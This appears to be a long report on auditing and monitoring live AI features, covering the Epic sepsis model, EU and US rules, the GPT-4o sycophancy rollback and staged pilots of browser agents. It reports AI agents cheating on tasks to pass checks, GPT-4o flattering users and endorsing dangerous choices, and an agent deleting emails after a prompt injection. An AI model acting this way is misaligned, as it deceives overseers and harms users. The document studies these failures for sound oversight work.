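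Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. *External Validation* found that, with alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including 843 (33%) of those with sepsis, and missed the other 1,709. About 88% of the flagged stays were false alarms. Flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model did better than chance. But the alerts matter most for patients whom doctors would otherwise have treated late, and the model flagged only 183 of those. That is one in every 38 flagged stays, and an alert could have helped these patients only if somebody noticed it.

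Part of the gap between Epic's result and Michigan's came from the definition of sepsis. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to define sepsis. The researchers did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but they thought billing codes were too imprecise to be useful to doctors. An auditor who accepts the developer's definition of a right answer may only confirm the developer's score.

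The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably already suspects an infection, so a later warning is of little use. Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed such criticisms and let hospitals adjust the model to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, the reverse of the usual shadow deployment. The table shows the new version's results with alerts set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

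| Health system | Area under the curve | Score needed for an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis | High scores to check per case within four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 69 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 60 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 24 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 43 |

The new version beat the old one at every site and every alert level. But the score needed for an alert varied so much that one hospital's setting would be badly wrong at another, even though each had adjusted the model to its own patients. This is a strong reason to test a feature wherever people use it. The figures also slightly overstate the model's performance, because the researchers left out sepsis that began within the first hour before a blood count was available, 10% to 30% of cases. Neither study measured whether the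 alerts saved lives.

In August 2025, four years after the critical study and three years after the replacement appeared, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version. Even the University of Michigan, where the first test took place, used it for alerts until switching in late 2024. A feature can stay in use for years after an audit produces a clear, public result if nobody has to act on that result.

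### What to measure in a live feature

A feature needs several measurements because each misses faults that others catch. For medical AI, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* sorts them into technical, clinical and organisational measures. Technical measures include errors, delays and changes in the inputs. Clinical measures cover harm to patients, including late diagnoses, and how often doctors override the system. Organisational measures show whether staff have the right training and whether they use the system in ways its maker didn't intend. The furniture shop could replace the clinical measures with counts of wrong refunds, leaked addresses and drafts that staff rewrite.

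Accuracy needs a human reader, as the shop found when its canary counted fluent wrong answers as successes. Drift in inputs, meaning a change in what users send, is easier to automate. *AEGIS*, a proposed system for governing medical AI after release, detects it with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of numbers. Suppose the shop measures how long customers' messages are. F₁(x) is the share of January's messages with at most x words, and F₂(x) is the same share for June. The test looks for the largest gap between them:

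D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|.

If 60% of January's messages had at most 50 words and only 35% of June's did, D is at least 0.25. With n messages in each set, D is usually considered more than chance, at the 5% level, if it exceeds roughly 1.36 · √(2/n). For one day's messages from each month, n is 5,000 and the limit is about 0.027. A change of three percentage points in the share of short messages would therefore set off an alarm, although it probably makes no difference to the answers. With this much data, the shop should decide how big a shift would matter and ignore smaller ones, or its staff will start silencing the alarms.

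Effects on different groups can disappear in an average. Suppose 80% of the shop's customers write in English and 20% in Spanish, and the assistant answers 90% of each group's messages correctly. After an update, it gets 94% right in English and 74% in Spanish. The overall figure is

0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 74% = 90%,

exactly as before, although wrong answers in Spanish have gone from 10% to 26%. *Beyond overall accuracy* warns of the same problem in software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis. It recommends checking subgroups separately and, for programmes with little money, a minimum of version records, counts of referrals, occasional checks against confirmed diagnoses and fixed conditions for raising the alarm.

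Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of ways to reduce such unfairness in medical algorithms. About 85% of the studies reported success, but none tested its method in real clinical use. The literature search stopped at the end of November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so the review can't show what works for language models.

Complaints and incidents are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the most biased. Complaints rise when a feature gains users, so the shop should divide them by the number of conversations. Customers who never learn that their address leaked will not complain. An incident is a single event serious enough to investigate regardless of the average. The *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* asks health agencies to specify in advance which results would lead them to retrain or suspend a system, and the shop should do the same in its proposal.

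*AEGIS* uses fixed conditions to sort each proposed update into approval, conditional approval, review by clinicians or rejection. It also monitors the version in use and can raise a separate alarm. Each update has to stay above an absolute minimum, and *AEGIS* also compares it with a fixed reference. In a test on sepsis prediction, the seventh version went to clinicians because it had fallen below this reference. The fixed reference avoids the problem with OpenAI's comparisons between successive versions of GPT-2, in which small changes could add up unnoticed.

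Fitness for purpose is the last measure, and the shop already has one in the share of customers who have to write again.

### An audit from start to finish

An audit requires somebody to decide what the measurements mean. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of them then at Google, set out a five-step method for companies to audit their own systems before release. The steps work just as well on a feature already in use.

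The auditors begin with scoping, in which they establish what the feature is for, which principles it should meet and whom it could harm. For the shop, they find the original proposal and check whether the assistant now does anything the proposal did not mention. In the mapping step, they work out who built the feature, who runs it and who is affected, and they interview some of these people. They then collect documents, such as test results and descriptions of the model and its data. They count a missing document as a finding, because they cannot check the feature against promises that were never written down.

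In the fourth step, testing, the auditors try to make the feature fail and rank the risks they find by likelihood and severity. At the shop, the leaked address would rank well above a clumsy greeting, even though the leak is rare and the greeting happens every day. In the final step, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the first step, agree on repairs with the product team and write a report.

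The auditors set the standard before they see any results, as the shop did in its proposal. Their weakness is that they work for the company. They can insist on a report, but if the head of customer service can ignore it, the shop will end up like the hospitals that kept the old sepsis model.

### What European law requires

Legal duties can deal with that weakness, because they require somebody to act. Few of the current rules on AI bind private companies yet:

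| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Adopted, but applies from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Makers of these systems and organisations that use them |
| US memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI | In force | Federal agencies |
| California's law on frontier AI | In force since January 2026 | Developers of the most capable models |
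| US bank guidance of 2026 | Voluntary | Nobody |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Nobody |
| Three proposals in the US Congress | Not yet law | Nobody |

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements to two groups of high-risk systems. The first group is systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit, education and policing. The second is AI in products that EU law already regulates for safety, such as medical devices and machinery. The furniture assistant is in neither group, but if the shop used the same language model to rank job applicants, that feature would be high-risk.

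Article 72 requires the provider, the organisation that puts a system on the market, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The provider must have a written monitoring plan and check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. If the provider has reason to think it doesn't, Article 20 requires the provider to immediately correct the system, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it from customers, as appropriate.

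Organisations that use a high-risk system, which the Act calls deployers, must also monitor it. If it may endanger people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Providers must report serious incidents, such as severe harm to someone's health, within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. If a provider does nothing, national authorities can order the system's withdrawal.

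On paper, the Act covers much of what was missing in the sepsis case. A hospital would have to monitor the model, the vendor would have to collect results from all its hospitals, and a serious failure would require a decision. But the Act doesn't require anyone to withdraw a system because it has become pointless. A hiring tool could meet every requirement and still pick no better employees than a manager would by reading CVs.

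These duties have not started yet. The Act originally set deadlines of August 2, 2026 for the sensitive uses and August 2, 2027 for regulated products. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first original deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but also more time to sell systems without a monitoring plan.

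The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. This protects companies from having to rebuild old products, but it also discourages thorough repairs. A company with an ageing hiring tool may prefer to leave its faults alone, since fixing them thoroughly would bring the tool under the Act.

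Some of the Act's prohibitions already apply, including a ban since February 2025 on most systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools. European companies must therefore retire those features, which Microsoft did voluntarily in 2022.

### What US rules require

The clearest American duty to stop using a failing AI system binds only the federal government. In March 2024 the White House budget office ordered agencies to stop using AI that affected people's rights or safety if it didn't meet minimum practices. A new memorandum replaced that order in April 2025 but kept the duty for "high-impact" AI, which it defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

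An agency must test such a system before using it and assess its likely impact. It must then monitor the system for poor performance and harm, train the staff who use it, keep human oversight and give people a way to challenge decisions. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. If a system doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using it.

This reverses the usual position, in which a feature continues until somebody proves that it should end. The agency must be able to show that the practices are in place, or stop using the system. But its chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, for instance because following it would increase the overall risk or get in the way of critical work. Small pilots of limited length can also be exempt. That exemption makes sense because pilots gather the evidence that the rule demands, but an agency could be tempted to keep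 calling a system a pilot to stay exempt.

For everyone else, the main federal text on retiring AI systems is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It recommends that organisations have procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely and decide who is responsible for switching off a system whose results no longer match its intended use. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI lists what to consider before a shutdown: how long to keep data, how to secure it, and which other systems depend on the one being retired. It also lists users' "emotional entanglement" with the system, which few official texts at the time treated as an obstacle to retirement.

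California's law on the most capable models requires their developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Like the companies' own frameworks, it concerns catastrophic risks, so it does not cover the shop's assistant. The three major proposals in Congress also concern frontier AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One would require approval before release, and another would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None would override stronger state laws.

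### Who does the auditing

Most of these rules rely on organisations to audit themselves, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. Insiders have access to the logs, the complaints and the people who understand the system. They also work with the people who built it and usually have a sales target to meet. Their results may be honest, but they decide what to test and which results to publish.

Results from outside tests of models have become easier to compare. On December 1, 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, and it has committed to publishing every result. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, most public safety data comes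 from developers' own tests.

One benchmark tests AI agents on 25 ordinary tasks in which they could cheat, for example by passing a check without doing the work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Google's models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a company that switches from one Google model to another could greatly change its feature's behaviour. The ranking also depends on the test. When attackers hid instructions in material the model had to read, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases against it, compared with 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

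Even the lowest cheating rate may be too high. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents get such chances many times a day. If an agent meets 100 of them and cheats independently in 0.8% of cases, the chance that it cheats at least once is

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

Gray Swan has interests of its own, since it sells AI security and developed 12 of its new benchmarks with Nvidia. It says it funds the public tests itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's model did poorly, which is some evidence for this, but a regulator would still want more than one tester.

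The bigger limitation is that Gray Swan, like the safety frameworks, examines models and not the features built on them. An outside tester can't see the shop's instructions, its customers' complaints or the share of customers who write again.

The Michigan researchers were unusually well placed to audit the model because they had not built it and could use the hospital's records to check what happened to each patient. Other business customers are in a similar position because they hold the results and have no product to defend, although managers who have staked their reputations on buying a product have a reason to defend it. If the shop rents a finished assistant from a vendor, its support staff may be the best auditors it can get.

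Auditors also need to see what a system is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

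## An update to GPT-4o passes its tests and is rolled back (April 2025)

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update four days later because it flattered users. AI researchers call this fault sycophancy, the tendency of a model to please users instead of giving honest or useful answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update passed the company's checks and why OpenAI released it even though some of its testers had doubts.

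Some of the flattery was silly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists users' reports of dangerous replies, in which ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication and told someone they were a messenger from God.

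### The checks before release

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. Engineers tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. For the April update, they built many candidates and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. The version eventually selected, known inside the company as HH, went through four kinds of checks.

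| Check | What OpenAI did | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Ran the model on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Had experienced staff talk to the model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check" | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Tried requests from malicious users, and high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide | Among the best of the candidates |
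| Small A/B test | Gave the model to a small number of users and recorded thumbs up and down, preferences and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might cause. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, though it used those results more to track progress than to stop releases. None of the tests it ran before a release measured sycophancy, even though sycophancy is against its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

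### How thumbs up led to flattery

OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. In April, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs up and thumbs down that people had given ChatGPT's answers. This signal is useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs up to answers that agree with them.

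Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. The main reward signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.9. (All these numbers are invented.) If the thumbs have a share λ of the total weight, training favours the frank answer only if

0.8(1 − λ) + 0.5λ > 0.6(1 − λ) + 0.9λ, so λ < 1/3.

Training still favours frankness when thumbs ratings carry 20% of the weight, but it favours flattery if other changes weaken the main signal until the ratings' effective share is 40%. Engineers could have tested each change separately and found nothing wrong.

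The update also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. It had no evidence that memory makes sycophancy worse in general.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, OpenAI had previously shown users millions of pairs of answers and trained GPT-4o updates on their choices. The A/B test then used preferences and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to judge a model that OpenAI had already trained to win users' approval.

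### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected users to find the changes fairly subtle. Staff then spent two days watching usage and feedback while complaints spread online. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions for every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that all users were back on an older version by late Tuesday.

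OpenAI rolled the update back quickly, but it had also expanded the release from a small A/B test to everyone in about a day, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If it had stopped at 1% of them for the weekend, about five million people could still have tried the model, probably enough for somebody to post the strange answers online.

The rollback restored an earlier version that was also too sycophantic. OpenAI went back to a late-March update, known internally as GG. Chief executive Sam Altman had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. It adjusted GG's system prompt instead, although it later acknowledged that system prompts affect a model's answers less than training does.

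The two journalists interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The cases don't prove that ChatGPT caused the crises, and they aren't limited to the few days when HH was in use. But they suggest that the public complaints in April concerned only the most obvious part of the problem.

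GG's faults also made it a poor standard for judging the next update. OpenAI's comparisons between successive versions of GPT-2 had the same weakness.

### The decision to launch

Before the release, the update's measurements were good, but some expert testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI chose to launch it because users in the A/B test had liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

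OpenAI's choice was partly defensible at the time. The company said that its testers were not looking specifically for sycophancy and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. It could not release much if it cancelled a release whenever an employee felt vaguely uneasy. But the journalists' reporting suggests that the warning was more specific. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had said that HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on the company's Slack to discuss sycophancy.

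OpenAI should have given the expert testers' warning more weight, even though it was vague. It uses these testers to find problems that automated tests and A/B tests miss, so good results on those tests are a weak reason to dismiss what the testers find. In this case, the A/B result should have made OpenAI more suspicious.

To see why, suppose that one candidate in ten is too flattering, and that testers object to 60% of the flattering candidates and 10% of the others. After an objection, the chance that a candidate is flattering is

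(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40%.

The candidate then wins its A/B test. If flattering candidates win 90% of the time and the others 50%, the chance rises to

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 55%.

The exact figures don't matter. As long as flattery helps a model win, a win can't count as evidence against flattery.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a note on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its expert testers. He also praised the account and compared it to a good report on a computer outage. Waiting would have done little harm, since people could have kept using the existing model while OpenAI spent another week asking the testers what bothered them.

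### User approval and user benefit

A larger A/B test would not have helped. Suppose users give a thumbs up to 70% of rated answers from the old version and 72% from the new one, only because the new one flatters them. With 1,000 rated answers in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000) ≈ 2 percentage points.

Chance would often obscure a difference of that size, so the flattering version would come out ahead in about 84% of such tests. With 100,000 rated answers in each group, the standard error falls to 0.2 points and the flattering version comes out ahead almost every time. The larger test measures more precisely which version users like, but it also makes the wrong launch decision almost certain.

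Unlike the furniture shop's address leak, which was rare, ChatGPT's flattery was common enough for users to notice within a weekend, but it counted as a success on OpenAI's measure.

A longer test might have worked better if people tire of compliments. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure, but it is still a kind of approval. Users were also more likely to return to HH daily, and many protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026.

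OpenAI's spokesperson told the journalists that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, since somebody who uses ChatGPT every day to write code is probably getting something out of it. But somebody who comes back every night to hear that they have discovered a new law of physics raises the return rate just as much. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed another 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use does harm, but it is a good reason not to treat heavy use as proof of benefit.

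Averages also hide harm to small groups. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If all of them had switched from approval to disapproval, and everyone rated equally often, the overall approval rate would have fallen by less than 0.1 percentage points, but some of the people at greatest risk liked the answers.

Testers can check for sycophancy without asking users whether they are pleased. According to the Model Spec, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. A tester can therefore submit each business plan in a set twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a rival's, and count how often the verdict changes. The furniture shop can more simply measure the share of customers who have to write again.

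### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI announced six changes on May 2:

- It would treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality, as grounds to block a launch, even if A/B results looked good.
- In some cases it would add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users would try a model and comment on it before launch.
- It would give spot checks and hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
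- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's first and most important promise was to block launches on the basis of imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, which would have covered HH. Zvi Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer, welcomed this as a kind of veto for the expert testers and was astonished that OpenAI had not already worked that way. He would go further and require OpenAI to identify the problem before launching whenever the testers agree that something feels wrong.

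He was more sceptical of the alpha phase. He objected that an alpha is itself a release for many purposes, so OpenAI should not start one with a model it would be unwilling to release to everyone. He is right as far as the individual user is concerned, because a volunteer whom the model encourages to stop taking medication is in as much danger as any other user and did not accept that danger by agreeing to try a new chatbot.

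An alpha phase would still have been useful in April because it limits how many people a bad model reaches and collects written comments, whereas the A/B test collected mostly clicks. OpenAI's most vocal users disliked HH immediately, and similar volunteers would probably have reported the problem. They would be less likely to notice a subtler problem in a model they enjoyed using. OpenAI should therefore require a model to pass the same safety checks before an alpha as before a general release, and use the alpha to find what those checks missed.

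### Whether the changes were made

In July 2025, Georgetown Law could not tell from public information whether OpenAI had carried out its fixes, and also asked who had approved the April update.

Better evidence came about a week later with GPT-5. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), describes a sycophancy score, where lower is better, that OpenAI used both to train the model and to test it. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. OpenAI also checked random samples of answers from early A/B tests, and the share that were sycophantic was lower for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. This corrected the main fault in the April A/B test, because OpenAI now measured sycophancy as well as how much people liked the answers.

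OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to do well on this kind of score, so the model might partly have learned to satisfy the scoring system. Outside research makes that less worrying. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a study from the City University of New York and King's College London that found a later model, GPT-5.2, substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found a similar improvement in GPT-5.6 Sol, which less often fed users' possible delusions or made them rely too heavily on the chatbot.

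OpenAI now appears to check even small personality changes. Some users found GPT-5 cold, so the company made it friendlier in August 2025. It announced the change and reported that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. But the commercial pressure remained. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

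The promise to test models against the Model Spec took longer to fulfill. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) published 596 prompts covering every section of the Spec that applies to text, with another AI model grading the answers. GPT-4o complied with the Spec in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Instant in 82% and GPT-5.3 Instant in 84%. The prompts describe simple everyday situations and test 225 separate rules, with an average of fewer than three prompts per rule. They would be useful for noticing a broad decline, but a model could get considerably worse on one rule without much effect on its overall score.

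It is less clear whether a bad sycophancy result would now block a launch. The sycophancy section of the GPT-5 report gives no score at which OpenAI would have held the model back. OpenAI has since made some behaviour tests binding, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking alignment evaluations" that a model must pass before wider use inside the company. OpenAI introduced them along with other safeguards against harmful hacking by its models. The card also reports tests of emotional reliance, on which GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, but OpenAI does not list these as grounds for blocking a launch.

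OpenAI still has much discretion over whether to release a model that does badly in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that in simulated conversations about self-harm, a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ChatGPT users did significantly worse than the model it replaced. OpenAI released it in August 2026 anyway, because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable answers.

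This decision had a better basis than the one in April 2025, since the live experiments counted bad answers as well as satisfied users. But the simulated conversations are deliberately difficult in ways that are rare in ordinary use, so a live experiment could easily miss a decline that shows up in the simulations. OpenAI said it would investigate the disagreement between the two results after the launch, but Mowshowitz's rule for expert testers would have required it to investigate before launching.

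## AI agents tried out under human supervision (2025–2026)

OpenAI took about a day to return ChatGPT's users to an older version of GPT-4o. Such a rollback is much less useful for an AI agent, because it doesn't restore files the agent has deleted. Qi, Li and colleagues point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) that an attack that makes a chatbot write something misleading can make an agent leak data or run harmful code. A small mistake early in a task can also grow over the steps that follow.

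Agents are also harder to test without consequences. Shadow deployment works while the furniture shop's assistant only drafts replies. If it also books deliveries, it has to press the courier's "confirm" button to see the next page, and that books a real delivery. Developers can build imitation websites for tests, but the agent eventually has to act on real ones. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic therefore released their browser agents to limited groups of users first and asked those users to supervise them.

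### Operator and its successors

OpenAI released Operator to a limited group on January 23, 2025. It views web pages through screenshots and controls a mouse pointer and keyboard. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave the model 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, eight of which a user could have reversed within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe. Operator sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed labels from many emails at once, ordered the wrong food, and set a medication reminder for the wrong date. With only 100 tasks, the true rate of these more serious mistakes could plausibly be from 2% to 11%.

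OpenAI's main remedy was to make Operator ask the user for confirmation before it completes a purchase, sends an email or does anything else that affects the outside world. In a test with 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. On sensitive sites such as email services, a "watch mode" also pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. Operator refuses some tasks, including bank transactions and share trading.

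OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. If Operator asks for confirmation 92% of the time, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes it shows them (0.90 / 0.92) to reach that reduction. The test measured how often Operator asks, but did not measure how often users notice mistakes.

OpenAI later replaced Operator's model with a version of the newer o3 that it had trained further on when to ask and when to refuse. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can also run code and read files from connected services. The table shows how often each agent did the right thing in tests, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

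| What the agent should do | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for confirmation when an action calls for it | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Ignore irrelevant instructions on a web page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Keep private data in the conversation from an attacker | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Refuse to fetch private data for an attacker | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Refuse high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |

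ChatGPT agent did worse than the o3 version of Operator on four of these five measures, although it had more tools and so could do more damage. OpenAI added protections around the model, such as automatic monitors, limits on what its code could download, and switching off ChatGPT's memory. It also said that 91% understated the true confirmation rate. For the most consequential actions, the rate was 100% for payments and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. Higher rates for these actions are sensible because a missed confirmation matters much more for a payment than for a calendar entry.

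### Anthropic's browser agent

In August, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on Anthropic's pilot of a similar agent, Claude for Chrome, which works inside the user's own browser. Anthropic invited 1,000 Max plan subscribers and asked for people without sensitive or safety-critical setups (*Piloting Claude for Chrome*). Users chose which websites the agent could enter, and it asked for permission before publishing, making purchases or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked it from sites with financial services, adult content or pirated material.

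Anthropic was most worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document to trick an agent into acting against its user's wishes. In one test, Claude deleted a user's emails without asking after reading an email that said messages had to be deleted for security and that no further confirmation was needed. Anthropic ran 123 such test cases in an experimental mode where the agent works with little supervision, and 23.6% of attacks succeeded. New defences lowered the rate to 11.2%.

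Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when releasing such an agent would be a good idea. At that rate, an agent that met ten independent attacks would have about a 70% chance (1 − 0.888¹⁰) of falling for at least one. Anthropic didn't recommend the unsupervised mode, but that meant the safety of the pilot depended mostly on its users.

Anthropic widened access as its test results improved.

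| Time | Who could use the agent | Test attacks | Success with earlier defences | Success with new defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 123 cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | An automated attacker with 100 attempts per setting | 7.6% (Opus 4.5) | 1.4% (Opus 4.5) |
| 2026 | Every paid plan | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 16.7% (Opus 4.5) | 0% to 0.3% (newer models) |

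The rates come from different tests, so they don't show a continuous decline. In November Anthropic reported that, with its best safeguards, 1.4% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded, and warned that even 1% was a meaningful risk. Professional testers later wrote stronger attacks, and 16.7% of them succeeded against the same model with the best safeguards from that November. The rate was higher because the earlier test, on which Anthropic partly based a wider release, had been too easy.

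The first defences were also much less effective against the November attacker than they had been in August. They reduced its success rate against one older model, Sonnet 4, only from 13.8% to 10.7%, while the improved safeguards cut it to 2.0%.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes what changed for the general release. Anthropic trained its models on a growing library of attacks, some found by monitoring real use. Separate programs now look for hidden instructions in web pages and compare each planned action with what the user requested. Users no longer have to approve every action, though they can choose to. With these defences in place, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and the few that succeeded against Fable 5 were in low-severity scenarios.

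This is progress, and Anthropic was right to retire its original test once every attack in it failed. But in its three announcements, Anthropic reports how often its own test attacks succeeded, not how many attacks pilot users encountered. A pilot is also a poor way to measure this risk, because few criminals would bother to hide instructions for a product with 1,000 users. A pilot with few attacks is therefore weak evidence of what will happen when the product has millions.

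### Recidiviz tries out AI in parole offices

Recidiviz, a non-profit, makes software for prisons and for probation and parole agencies. Officers there often have caseloads of 80 to 100 people or more, and many already use general AI tools for their paperwork. One Recidiviz tool transcribes an officer's meetings with the people they supervise and organises the important information. The tool takes no action itself, but an officer may act on its notes, so someone could lose their freedom because of an error.

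Inagaki (2026), in *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*, describes four phases for this tool.

| Phase | Testers | What Recidiviz staff review | Weekly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 1–2, with Recidiviz present | Every output, within two business days | 20 meetings |
| Limited unsupervised | Up to 5 | Every output, with automatic checks alongside | 50 meetings |
| Capped unsupervised | Up to 10, with full caseloads | 10%, including everything flagged | 200 meetings |
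| General availability | Up to 20 | A statistically meaningful sample, with automatic checks on everything | None |

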